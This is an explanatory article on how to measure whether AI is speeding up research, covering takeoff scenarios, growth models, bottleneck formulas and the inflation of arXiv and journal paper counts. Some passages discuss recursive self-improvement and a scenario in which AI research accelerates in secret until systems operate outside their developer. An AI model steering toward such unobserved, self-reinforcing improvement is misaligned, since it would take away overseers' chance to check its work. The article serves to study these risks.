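# Measuring whether AI is speeding up research: publication, patent and other indicators

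## Why the speed of research matters and what publication data record

Research acceleration is a rise in the rate at which people and machines produce new knowledge. Artificial intelligence (AI) may be causing one, since AI systems now write code, run experiments and prove theorems. Nobody can observe the rate of discovery directly, so people must infer changes in it from the records research leaves, chiefly papers, citations and patents. Researchers in scientometrics, the quantitative study of science through such records, have done this since the 1960s. Most of the field's familiar tools are count-based metrics, which add up items without measuring what each one contributes.

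That shortcut worked well enough when a paper took its authors months of work. It works less well now, because the AI systems that might speed up discovery also make it easy to write a paper with little to report. If the number of papers doubles, knowledge may have doubled too, or it may not have grown at all.

### Why AI research is a special case

Faster research in materials science leads to better materials, while faster AI research leads to better AI, which can do more AI research. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". Today this is usually called takeoff, a period in which AI systems improve quickly because AI does much of the research that improves them.

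Specialists disagree about how such a loop would run. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI research automation, meaning the use of AI to do AI research and development work that people did before. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes four views that participants might hold. In the first, progress is explosive. AI initially adds perhaps 20% to the pace of research, then multiplies it by ten, a hundred and a thousand as each generation of systems takes over more of the work. In the second, the same automation occurs, but the research yields too little to keep the gains compounding, and capabilities level off. The third stresses bottlenecks and draws on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, the whole cannot run more than ten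 times faster, however quickly machines do the rest. In the fourth, the job itself grows, and researchers keep finding that progress needs some new contribution that AI cannot yet make.

Formal models of research output express these four pictures as equations. The pictures are hard to tell apart early on, because all four begin with AI use rising and some tasks getting quicker. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data may not settle the dispute in advance, because each camp can readily explain contrary evidence. For example, when AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone who expected slow progress could see a limit on the models' general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the model to the computer.

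The speed of research matters because much of what must adapt to it will not speed up automatically. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and that AI progress could displace workers faster than they can retrain. Faster research might also produce dangerous capabilities before there are defences against them. People at AI companies would have less time to check work done by AI systems. Some people inside the industry share these worries. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

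### What "twice as fast" means

The speed-up factor is how many times faster research progresses with AI assistance than it would without it. At a factor of 2, a field makes two years' worth of progress in one year. If that speed-up began in January 2027, the field would reach by the end of that year what it would otherwise have reached at the end of 2028.

Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, amended its safety policy in April 2026 because its wording about doubled progress was ambiguous. The company meant a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities improve, but readers could take it to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which developers normally triple the computing they use and make their algorithms three times as efficient in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would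 fit two such years into one, and because the gains multiply, the result would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity, which is an input to progress, would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked forecasters about a similar idea in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025). It used a quantity called effective compute, which is how many times more computing developers would have needed to match a newer model using an older model's algorithms. If a company doubles its computing and also halves the computing its methods need, effective compute rises fourfold. A threefold acceleration means that effective compute grows as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Eight experts on AI forecasting gave this a median 20%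 chance of happening before 2029, and ten "superforecasters" (people with strong records on general questions) gave it 8%. The sample is tiny, and METR saw signs that some participants had understood the terms differently, despite considerable work on the definitions.

Both yardsticks compare the present with the past, but the speed-up factor compares it with a present in which AI does not help, which nobody can observe. If discoveries grow harder to make each year, AI might only keep the pace steady, and the record would show a flat line even though the true factor was 2. Conversely, a company that doubles its staff and its computers may go faster with no help from AI. For this reason, Anthropic's threshold requires that the rate of progress double and that automation, rather than headcount or computing, plausibly account for much of the doubling. It also helps to distinguish the pace of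 research from research productivity, the new knowledge produced per unit of effort, where effort includes people, equipment and computing.

### From money to use

Research can be thought of as a series of stages. People, money and computing support activities such as writing code and running experiments. These activities lead to documents, some of which contain new knowledge, and some of that knowledge is put to use. Each indicator measures one of these stages, and people who disagree about whether research is speeding up are often looking at different stages.

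Measures of research inputs include headcounts, budgets and stocks of computing. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking computing as a share of all spending on AI research, because a rising share could mean that machines are replacing labour. A rising share would not show that this had led to any discoveries.

Usage logs, most surveys and experiments that time people on tasks all measure activity. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) for every workday of human labour. OpenAI warns that some such figures are easy to gather but hard to interpret. It expects overall progress to lag behind them because tasks that are hard to automate become the new bottlenecks and because computing power is limited.

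Counts of papers and patents measure documents, and so do most comparisons between scientists who adopt AI and those who do not. Citation scores and novelty measures are meant to measure knowledge, but analysts compute them from documents, so problems in the documents affect them too. Lists of solved problems and records on fixed tasks come closer to measuring knowledge. In AI research the nearest equivalent is a capability index, which combines many tests of AI models into a single score, though that score reflects the computing developers bought as well as their ideas.

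Use is the last step, and it can change quite differently from the earlier steps. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, 2026) cites figures on software security flaws from the firm VulnCheck. The number of catalogued flaws was 45% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited by attackers was 10% higher. Exploitation can follow disclosure by months or years, which may explain part of the gap. Many of the extra flaws may also matter little.

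Benchmarks of what AI models can do are outside the chain. Toner and colleagues class them as possible leading indicators, because a capability exists before anyone adopts it, and class evidence of actual use inside companies as a trailing indicator. Benchmarks can give early warning of how research might change, but they don't show whether it has.

### The main data sources

Most of the public record comes from six kinds of source. In the table, a preprint is a paper that its authors post online before or without journal review.

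| Source | What it covers | How late it reports |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics, computer science and neighbouring fields, since 1991 | Days |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology, since 2013 | Days |
| SSRN | Working papers in economics, law and other social sciences, since the 1990s | Days to weeks |
| PubMed | Biomedical literature, mostly journal articles | Often months to a year or more after the work, because journals review first |
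| OpenAlex | An open catalogue of papers, authors and citations in all fields | As late as the sources it draws on; citations take years to build up |
| Patent offices | Applications and granted patents | Usually 18 months from first filing for applications, longer for grants |

The delays hide more progress when research speeds up. In December 2026, the newest public patent applications mostly date from mid-2025 or earlier. If research were moving twice as fast as before, an 18-month delay would hide as much progress as used to take three years.

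arXiv is the quickest of these sources with a long history, and it covers most of the AI research that anyone publishes. Its *Monthly Submissions* page has counts for every month since August 1991, for a total of 2,980,812 papers by 12 March 2026, and its *Usage Statistics* page offers a breakdown by subject. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. That works out at growth of roughly 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. A real acceleration would bend the curve in this way. So would cheap writing, and observers read the bend differently. Boboris, writing for arXiv, says that AI tools make certain aspects of research faster and easier. telescoper (2026), who blogs about astronomy, says that they make it easy to flood the server with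 boilerplate.

A server's rules also affect its counts. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Avasthi (2026) objects that the volunteer moderators' time, rather than the amount of science being done, now determines how much enters the record. Smaller servers had already restricted what they posted. Cohen (2026), the director of the social science server SocArXiv, says it turned away most papers on AI topics for about three months from November 2025. The engineering server engrXiv (2025) reported declining roughly half of its submissions after a wave of papers that sounded technical but made little sense. Counts of posted and submitted papers at engrXiv would therefore differ greatly, and neither would be a clean measure of engineering research.

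### Two questions that people run together

Evidence that science in general is accelerating does little to show that AI research is, and vice versa, but the same companies make claims about both. OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026) quotes Kevin Weil, then head of its science programme, as saying that "science is entering a new acceleration phase". OpenAI's September report on research acceleration concerns its own staff.

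Even measuring science as a whole may be too coarse, because an average over all fields would hide differences between them. METR looked for changes of slope in public records of discovery and found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. Progress in mathematics had more likely than not accelerated too, but this was poorly measured, and there was no clear change in the optimisation of algorithms.

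Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed about whether AI that could automate AI research would soon automate research in other fields. The answer depends largely on how much data such a system needs to learn a new task, and on how much a field relies on physical trial and error, where each experiment has to wait for the result of the last. AI research could therefore speed up sharply while biology, which has to wait for cells to grow, changes slowly for some time. Publication data are better suited to studying research in general than AI research, where they miss a great deal because the leading companies keep many results private and, as Toner and colleagues report, often use new models internally before releasing them.

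### Five tests for an indicator

Any proposed measure of acceleration can be put through the same five questions.

- Does it track knowledge, or only documents?
- How soon does it respond to a change?
- Does it have a baseline long enough to show what the normal pace was?
- How easily can people game it?
- Does it cover work that nobody publishes?

Monthly arXiv counts do well on speed and baseline but badly on the other criteria. METR reports that submissions in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but says the figures clearly cannot serve as an index of discoveries. OpenAI's internal data have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They cover unpublished work, but the company began tracking experiments per researcher only in January 2025, so there is little record of the earlier pace for comparison.

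Goodhart's law describes how measures get gamed. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later supplied the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Universities that promote people for publishing get more publications, and some of the increase comes from splitting one result into several papers. People also find ways around rules meant to limit a count. arXiv's limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper expects large collaborations to take turns submitting.

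Measures of AI research are no less vulnerable to distortion. Chan and colleagues warn that test questions can leak into the data used to train models, and that companies may publish strong results and omit weak ones. Investors and regulators both watch these numbers, which gives companies reasons to overstate or understate them. Paper counts would have lost some of their value even if nobody had tried to raise them, because a paper stopped being reliable evidence of effort once it could be written quickly.

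Most public indicators miss unpublished work, which could matter most in a takeoff. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research speeds up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company that built them. METR's finding on optimisation illustrates the problem. AI companies have announced efficiency gains from their own tools, yet the public records show no clear change of slope. This could be because little has changed or because the companies are keeping their best improvements to themselves, and public data cannot distinguish between the two.

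## What theory predicts an acceleration would look like in the data

Economists who study growth describe research with an equation called the idea production function. Its usual form goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. In the notation of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), it is

g = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

where g is the growth rate of knowledge and the other symbols mean the following.

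- A is the existing stock of knowledge, which economists usually infer from productivity.
- S is research effort, counted in researchers or their AI equivalents.
- α is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ (lambda) is the payoff to extra effort. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is the rate at which discovery gets harder as knowledge accumulates. Economists call this "fishing out".

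With the essay's values, λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4, doubling the number of researchers makes knowledge grow about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the amount of existing knowledge cuts its growth rate to about a fifth if research effort stays the same. Steady growth therefore requires effort to keep increasing. If effort rises 4% a year, roughly the historical rate, knowledge grows at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

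Suppose AI doubles research effort overnight, after which effort goes back to growing at 4%. The growth rate of knowledge jumps from 1.25% to 2.1%, then slows because each discovery makes the next one harder. Half of the extra growth is gone after about 16 years. Knowledge ends up 24% above its old path and grows at its old rate. In a more recent model, *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), the intensity of research also mainly determines the long-run level of technology, while population growth determines the long-run growth rate. Some versions of that model produce cycles with no outside cause, so even a real rise in the pace of discovery need not come from AI.

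The burst would be much shorter in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a doubling of effort equals a year or less of ordinary growth, and with the same λ, half of the extra speed would disappear within a year.

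For the pace to stay high, AI has to keep adding effort. If the number of effective researchers grew fivefold every year for a decade, the essay's version of the equation would give more than 300 years' worth of normal technological progress. Better AI might supply that effort itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask by what percentage the flow of new improvements rises when the stock of them rises by 1%, with all outside inputs held fixed. If the increase is below 1%, growth fades. At exactly 1%, growth stays constant, and above 1% it speeds up without outside help, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They estimate that AI would cross this threshold if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and rising, though this estimate is rough because it relies on engineers'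 reports of how much AI helps them. Even below the threshold, research could run much faster than it would without AI.

### Ideas getting harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the fishing-out effect by dividing growth rates by research effort, which they counted as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. A follow-up cited by the blog Nintil applied the method outside the United States and found a similar decline.

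A decline of 5% a year halves research productivity in about 14 years. If the number of researchers stayed level, AI would have to speed up research by a factor of 2 over that time just to hold growth steady. Over two years, the same decline would hide an AI contribution of about 10%. Small early gains are therefore the easiest to miss, unless the analyst first estimates how fast research would have slowed without AI.

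That estimate depends on how productivity is measured. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that constant exponential growth is an odd standard for judging whether research is getting "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and there is no obvious reason why going from 32 million to 64 million should take as few people as going from one to two. Measured as transistors added per researcher, productivity has risen enormously. The objection doesn't invalidate Bloom and colleagues' numbers, but it matters for detecting an acceleration, because a series can speed up in absolute terms while slowing down in percentage terms. Researchers therefore have to choose between the two measures before they look for one.

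### What a rise in papers can consist of

The idea production function has no papers in it. An identity connects the two:

papers = researchers × (ideas per researcher) × (papers written per idea) × (share of written papers that get published)

This is true by definition, since each term's denominator cancels with the term before it. An "idea" means a distinct new result, and "published" can include posting a preprint, as long as the meaning stays the same throughout. Multiplying the growth factors of the four terms gives the growth factor of papers.

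The following numbers are purely illustrative. They describe a field whose yearly output of papers doubles in two years.

| | Start | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 1,250 | × 1.25 |
| Ideas per researcher per year | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Papers written per idea | 2 | 2.5 | × 1.25 |
| Share published | 50% | 64% | × 1.28 |
| Papers per year | 500 | 1,000 | × 2 |

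Each change is modest. The field attracts some newcomers, researchers divide their results among slightly more papers, and they post drafts online that they would once have left unpublished. The field now produces 625 ideas a year instead of 500, but only because it has more people. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that research had become twice as fast.

The terms can also cancel out. If ideas per researcher doubled while companies published half as large a share of their work, the count would not change. Of the four terms, only the number of researchers is fairly easy to observe, and even that gets harder when people can use AI to write papers in fields where they have never worked. Monthly arXiv submissions roughly doubled from 2024 to 2026, which is consistent with many combinations of changes in the four terms.

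### The bottleneck formula

AI does not speed up all the work that goes into an idea. Suppose a project used to take one year, and AI makes a share s of that work k times faster. That part now takes s / k of a year and the rest still takes 1 − s, so the whole project runs

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law in its general form.

| Share of work AI speeds up | That work 2× faster | 10× faster | 100× faster | Instant |
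|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

In the top row, going from a tenfold speedup to instant completion adds almost nothing. That row describes a biologist who spends 30% of a project on reading, coding and writing, and the rest waiting for cells to grow and animals to age. A mathematician or programmer, who works almost entirely with text and computers, may be in one of the bottom two rows. Laboratory fields should therefore show a smaller rise. The rise should also come later, because a three-year animal study that begins with AI help in 2026 cannot report results before 2029.

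The formula assumes that the mix of work stays fixed. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) relaxes this assumption by letting a laboratory move money from tasks that have become cheap to tasks that are still slow, which raises the ceilings. If machines of all kinds account for a third of the budget and become infinitely good at their current tasks, progress runs 2.25 times faster in his model, compared with 1.5 times in the plain formula. If AI can do only half of those machine tasks, the figure drops to 1.44. The effect is much larger if infinitely capable machines also take over human research tasks. Progress could run 4 times faster if they took over a quarter of those tasks, and 225 times faster if they took over 90%.

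These multiples assume bottlenecks as strong as an earlier study estimated for the median scientific field. That study looked at differences between people on a team, so its result may not apply to machines. Benjamin Jones also gives an example from economics, where a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much.

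An economy with such bottlenecks would speed up late. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates one in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 when the simulation extrapolates from past automation in US business. If it instead extrapolates from the much faster computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, after machines have taken over the last bottleneck tasks. A modest early acceleration in the data would be compatible with either outcome.

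The formula may be too pessimistic for some fields, because AI can reduce the number of experiments as well as the time between them. According to Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, this depends on whether the problem has any structure to learn. If the results of different tests follow a pattern, AI may let a chemist skip most of the tests, but if the results are unrelated, it cannot tell the chemist which test to run next. The formula may be too optimistic for other fields, because, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out, a field may be unable to use a sudden large increase in research effort all at once, however cheap that effort is.

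Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that AI progress at Anthropic has become roughly twice as fast, although growth in the company's training compute did not speed up. METR attributes the faster progress mostly to AI. This counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps without faster growth in computing. Davidson finds a milder view more plausible, and the evidence is consistent with it: computing limits the speed-up to several times today's pace.

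### The apple-picking model

The bottleneck formula treats AI as something that makes research faster for as long as people use it. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a different possibility. Discoveries are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, slowly. AI agents pick quickly and cheaply, but only up to a certain height. If h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, then

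share of apples remaining = h × e^(−p − a) + (1 − h) × e^(−p)

where p is the effort people have put in multiplied by the rate at which they find apples, and a is the same for agents. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can. However much anyone spends on agents, the second term does not shrink.

Suppose there is a list of 1,000 open problems, and each year people solve a fifth of those that remain. At the start of the third year, AI agents arrive that can solve 36% of the remaining problems, and they solve them immediately.

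| Year | Solved, people only | Solved, with agents from year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 160 | 160 |
| 3 | 128 | 312 |
| 4 | 102 | 66 |
| 5 | 82 | 52 |

The agents bring progress forward by exactly two years, since two years of human work would also have left 64% of the problems unsolved (0.8 × 0.8). Progress stays two years ahead from then on, but the number of problems solved each year drops below its old path, because people still solve a fifth of the remaining problems each year and fewer remain. An analyst whose data ended in year 3 would report that discovery had more than doubled in speed.

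A stronger model can find improvements that earlier models couldn't, which sets off another burst of discoveries. Cunningham and Shetty still expect total progress to look fairly smooth, because new models arrive often, human discoveries put more improvements within the agents' reach, and AI also helps people with their own work. The bursts could grow into a self-sustaining acceleration, but only if there are enough undiscovered improvements just beyond the current agents' reach that each generation of AI improves the next by more than the previous generation improved it.

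The evidence for steeply falling returns came mostly from early 2026. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, entrants had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Two of the AI-assisted improvements saved about 1% each, compared with 21% for Muon, a training method that people devised. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect returns to fall steeply: agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all.

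Since then, METR reports, AI has found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and constructed a non-sofic group, a kind of algebraic object that mathematicians had not known to exist. Nobody would have called either problem low-hanging fruit. Both results still fit the model, because "low" means within an agent's reach, but that makes the model hard to refute by pointing to a difficult problem that AI has solved. Its claim about diminishing returns is easier to test. METR (2026) has proposed measuring how much can be spent on agents before further spending stops paying off compared with spending on people, and expects that amount to be smaller on problems that other agents have already worked on.

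A rise can be temporary for other reasons. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in which AI improves one part of a system until the other parts limit further gains or the improved part reaches a ceiling. For example, software that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models researchers who make discoveries by combining existing ideas. In this model, once automation passes a certain point, researchers combine ideas that are closer together, and further use of AI slows the growth of knowledge.

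### Signatures of the three patterns

A lasting acceleration, a one-time burst and document inflation can all begin with a sharp rise in papers, but they should differ in the following ways.

| What to observe | Lasting acceleration | One-time burst | Document inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per researcher | Usually rise, unless results stay private | Rise, then fall back | Rise and may stay high |
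| Solutions to problems listed in advance | Stay above the old path until the list runs low | Jump, then drop below the old path | No change |
| Finds between releases of new AI models | Continue at the higher rate | Dry up | No change |
| Difficulty of what gets solved | Spreads from easier to harder problems | Stays within the reach of current models | No change |
| Practical use of results | Keeps growing faster, after a delay | Steps up once | No change |
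| Fields that move first | Those with few physical bottlenecks | Those with many unsolved problems that agents can reach | Those where papers are easy to write and checks are light |

The last row is the weakest guide. The bottleneck formula would put searching for software vulnerabilities and optimising algorithms close together, since both happen on computers, but only the first has clearly sped up in public records. Besides secrecy, METR suggests three possible reasons: people may have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities, AI may be better at it, or the data on optimisation may be worse. Apple-picking is another possible reason, since people had already spent years on the public optimisation contests.

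The patterns can also occur together. A field might make many more real discoveries and publish many more thin papers in the same year. The number of solved problems would then rise sharply, and the number of papers would rise even more.

Lasting acceleration is hardest to tell apart from a series of bursts. If a new model appears every few months, the bursts merge into a continuous rise, and a chart of total discoveries can't distinguish the two. An experiment could distinguish them, at least for AI working alone. Researchers would give one fixed model a large budget and a set of open problems, then record how many it solves for each additional dollar. If the solutions stop coming while most of the problems remain open, the rise depends on the supply of new models. Researchers could then track whether each new model brings a larger burst than the one before.

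## Counts of papers and what inflates them

The number of papers rose sharply in 2026. Submissions to arXiv had grown by about 9% a year for three decades, according to Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London. *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2018) gives 4,275 papers for September 2006 and 10,570 for September 2017, a similar 8.6% a year. arXiv received 17,271 papers in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026). By September 2025 the monthly record was 26,000, according to the research institute Data & Society. A year later it was 40,363.

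### When and where the counts rose

Contaldi fitted a trend to the monthly totals since 2010, adjusting for the seasons and the number of weekdays in each month, and then looked for structural breaks, which are dates when the slope changes by more than past variation explains. There were two apart from the pandemic. The first came in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and is hard to separate from the recovery after the pandemic. Computer science accounts for this break. The number of computer science papers grew 24% a year from 2022 to late 2025, while the number in all other fields grew 8.1% a year, close to arXiv's usual pace. Three years of widespread chatbot use had no visible effect on the number of papers in those other fields.

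The second break came between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after companies released models that could work for long stretches on their own. This time growth picked up most outside computer science. (Contaldi had an AI agent gather the data, run the analysis and write the first draft.) The table gives Contaldi's figures for year-over-year growth in January–September totals. Every row except computer science leaves out papers also labeled computer science.

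| Field | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.1% | 43.6% |
| Quantum physics | 13.3% | 33.6% |
| Computer science | 23.9% | 33.0% |
| High-energy physics, theory | 4.3% | 21.6% |
| Condensed matter physics | 9.2% | 17.1% |
| Astrophysics | 12.1% | 14.3% |
| High-energy physics, experiment | 13.8% | 10.6% |
| Quantitative biology | 19.7% | −3.4% |

Mathematicians posted 3,945 papers in September 2025 and 8,203 in September 2026. The monthly number of combinatorics papers doubled between January and July 2026. January's count was typical, since METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* gives an average of 368 papers a month for 2025. The number of differential geometry papers nearly tripled in the year to September 2026, while the number in the most computational subfields grew by a factor of 1.6.

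Theoretical and experimental high-energy physics make a useful comparison because they share conferences, funders and publishing habits. Growth in theory papers sped up, while growth in experimental papers did not. The bottleneck formula predicts this, since experimenters have to wait for their machines. But document inflation would also produce the same pattern, because a language model can write a whole theory paper by itself but cannot run a particle accelerator.

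The size of the excess also depends on the baseline. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, extended the pre-ChatGPT trend in mathematics to August 2026 and found 36.8% more papers than the trend predicted. When they fitted the trend from 2020 instead of 2018, the excess was 62.1%. They prefer to compare mathematics with a weighted mixture of 18 other arXiv archives that had tracked it closely through 2025. By that comparison, mathematics was 11.9% above expectations in the first eight months of 2026, but this figure excludes any effect AI had on all the archives at once.

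World totals show a milder rise. Reviewer3's *The Acceleration of Scientific Publishing* (2026) starts from a 2024 paper by Hanson and colleagues, *The strain on scientific publishing*, which estimated that the world published 1.92 million articles in 2016 and 2.82 million in 2022. That is a 47% increase, or about 6.6% a year, almost all of it before ChatGPT existed. For later years Reviewer3 used OpenAlex, which counts more articles, with 5.70 million in 2022 and 7.23 million in 2025. Growth was 7.1% in 2023, 5.8% in 2024 and 11.9% in 2025, the highest since 2002. Reviewer3 sells automated reviews of manuscripts and so has an interest in the result, but it has published its code.

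### What inflates the count

Before AI, most of the growth in papers came from growth in the number of researchers. *The Memory of Science* (2016) estimates that between 1997 and 2012 scientific output grew 4% a year and the number of researchers grew 4–6% a year, so output per researcher was level or falling. China's output rose from 366,000 articles in 2015 to 1.18 million in 2025, accounting for a little over a fifth of the world's increase in Reviewer3's data. Indonesia's output grew more than thirteenfold.

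Newcomers may also explain part of the 2026 surge, though it is hard to say how much. Contaldi attributes two-thirds of the growth in mathematics to more distinct authors, but that figure comes from comparing single months. A mathematician who goes from two papers a year to four will appear in twice as many monthly lists, and so will look like an extra author in some of them. Nee and colleagues used eight-month windows and found that the share of authors with at least five submissions rose from 2.45% to 3.80%, and the share with at least ten from 0.21% to 0.49%.

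Any count per person also depends on team size. Whole counting credits each author with a full paper, while fractional counting divides the credit among them. If four researchers who each wrote one paper a year start putting all four names on all four papers, their output quadruples under whole counting but stays the same under fractional counting. *The Memory of Science* reports that the number of coauthors per paper in the natural sciences grew 4% a year for half a century, enough to make people's publication lists grow steadily with no extra work.

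In 2026 this distortion reversed direction. The average mathematics paper had 2.33 authors in September 2025 and 2.09 a year later, and Contaldi found that the number of single-author papers had risen 70% within a year in both mathematics and condensed matter physics. By Contaldi's figures, output per active mathematician rose by about 15% under whole counting and just over 25% under fractional counting. AI may now do work that once needed a coauthor, which would be a real gain, or people working alone may be posting text that a coauthor would have stopped.

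The most common explanation for the growth in papers is that AI has made them easier to write, and journal submissions give some idea of the size of this effect. Dahl (2026), who runs ScholarOne, a system through which many journals receive manuscripts, reports that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were 33% higher than a year before. They rose 81% at the smallest journals and 20% at the largest. Dahl points out that legitimate growth could produce the same pattern. Desk rejections, in which an editor turns a paper down without sending it to reviewers, are more informative. They rose 72% between 2022 and 2025, while all decisions on submissions rose 43%. Dahl also reports that the ratio of desk rejections to acceptances rose from 1.69 to 2.49. Together these figures imply that acceptances rose only about 17%, so a count of submissions would have shown about two and a half times as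 much growth as a count of accepted papers.

Some authors split one study into several papers. According to Gault (2026), arXiv says it sees more of these "salami" papers but gave no figure. Splitting should be detectable because it lowers the number of results in each paper.

Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fabricated or worthless articles, add papers to the count without adding research. Because mills hide what they do, investigators look for traces such as tortured phrases, the strange synonyms that software substitutes to disguise copied text. *Tortured phrases* (2021), named after these, also examined editorial dates in the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* and found 111 overlapping blocks of ten or more papers with identical dates for submission, revision or acceptance. Overloaded editors or bulk submissions from a mill might produce such blocks. Such evidence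 can discredit a journal, but it does not show how many mill papers there are across science.

Researchers can produce formulaic papers without committing fraud. A public health survey that records 100 exposures and 50 diseases offers 5,000 pairs to test, and each could become a paper with the same structure. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 250 pairs would appear linked by chance alone. AI lets researchers work through the pairs with little effort.

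Publishers can raise the count too. *What is wrong with MDPI* (2024), a polemical paper about a large open-access publisher, cites an analysis that found MDPI's output grew from 36,000 papers in 2017 to 167,000 in 2020 through special issues and fast decisions. That increase of 131,000 papers a year is about a seventh of the worldwide increase Hanson and colleagues found between 2016 and 2022, though many of MDPI's extra papers might otherwise have appeared elsewhere.

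Databases differ in what they include. OpenAlex has 3.85 million articles for 2016, twice as many as Hanson and colleagues counted, so joining the two series would create a false doubling. The average science journal in the Web of Science, a commercial index, grew from about 150 papers a year in 2001 to 250 in 2020, according to *Web of Science Core Collection's coverage expansion* (2023). The same paper warns that the count for the latest year is always too low because indexing takes time, which could hide a real recent acceleration.

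Counts of arXiv papers depend on which date the search uses. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, checked a claim by Woit, in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, that submissions in theoretical high-energy physics had roughly doubled around December 2025. Woit had used arXiv's default search setting, which dates each paper by its latest version. When Chang searched by original date, most of the jump disappeared. Fowlie simulated the effect with authors who post 250 papers a month and revise them about six months later. When these papers are counted by latest version, the most recent months include revised older papers as well as new ones, while earlier months lose the papers that were revised later. The monthly count therefore nearly doubles at the end, even though output is constant. Woit was still partly right, since Contaldi, using original dates and nine more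 months of data, finds a real but smaller break in that field in December 2025.

The last distortion is the rush to write about language models themselves. The number of papers in arXiv's main AI category grew 47% a year between 2022 and late 2025, which shows that the topic was popular but is weak evidence that research sped up. Avasthi says that the category grew more than sixfold in the two years to September 2026. Contaldi, who includes papers whose main category is something else, finds growth of about 40% a year, which would roughly double the count in two years. If the sixfold figure covers only papers with AI as their main category, much of the rise may come from authors and moderators choosing that category for papers they would previously have put elsewhere.

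### arXiv's cap and what followed

arXiv's two-paper limit changed what the series measures from October 2026 onwards. It also allows only three active submissions at a time, and Avasthi notes that rejected papers count toward the total. It was not the first such change. Gault lists three others within a year: arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025, began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one in January 2026, and announced one-year bans for careless AI-written papers in May. All of these rules would tend to lower the count without any change in research.

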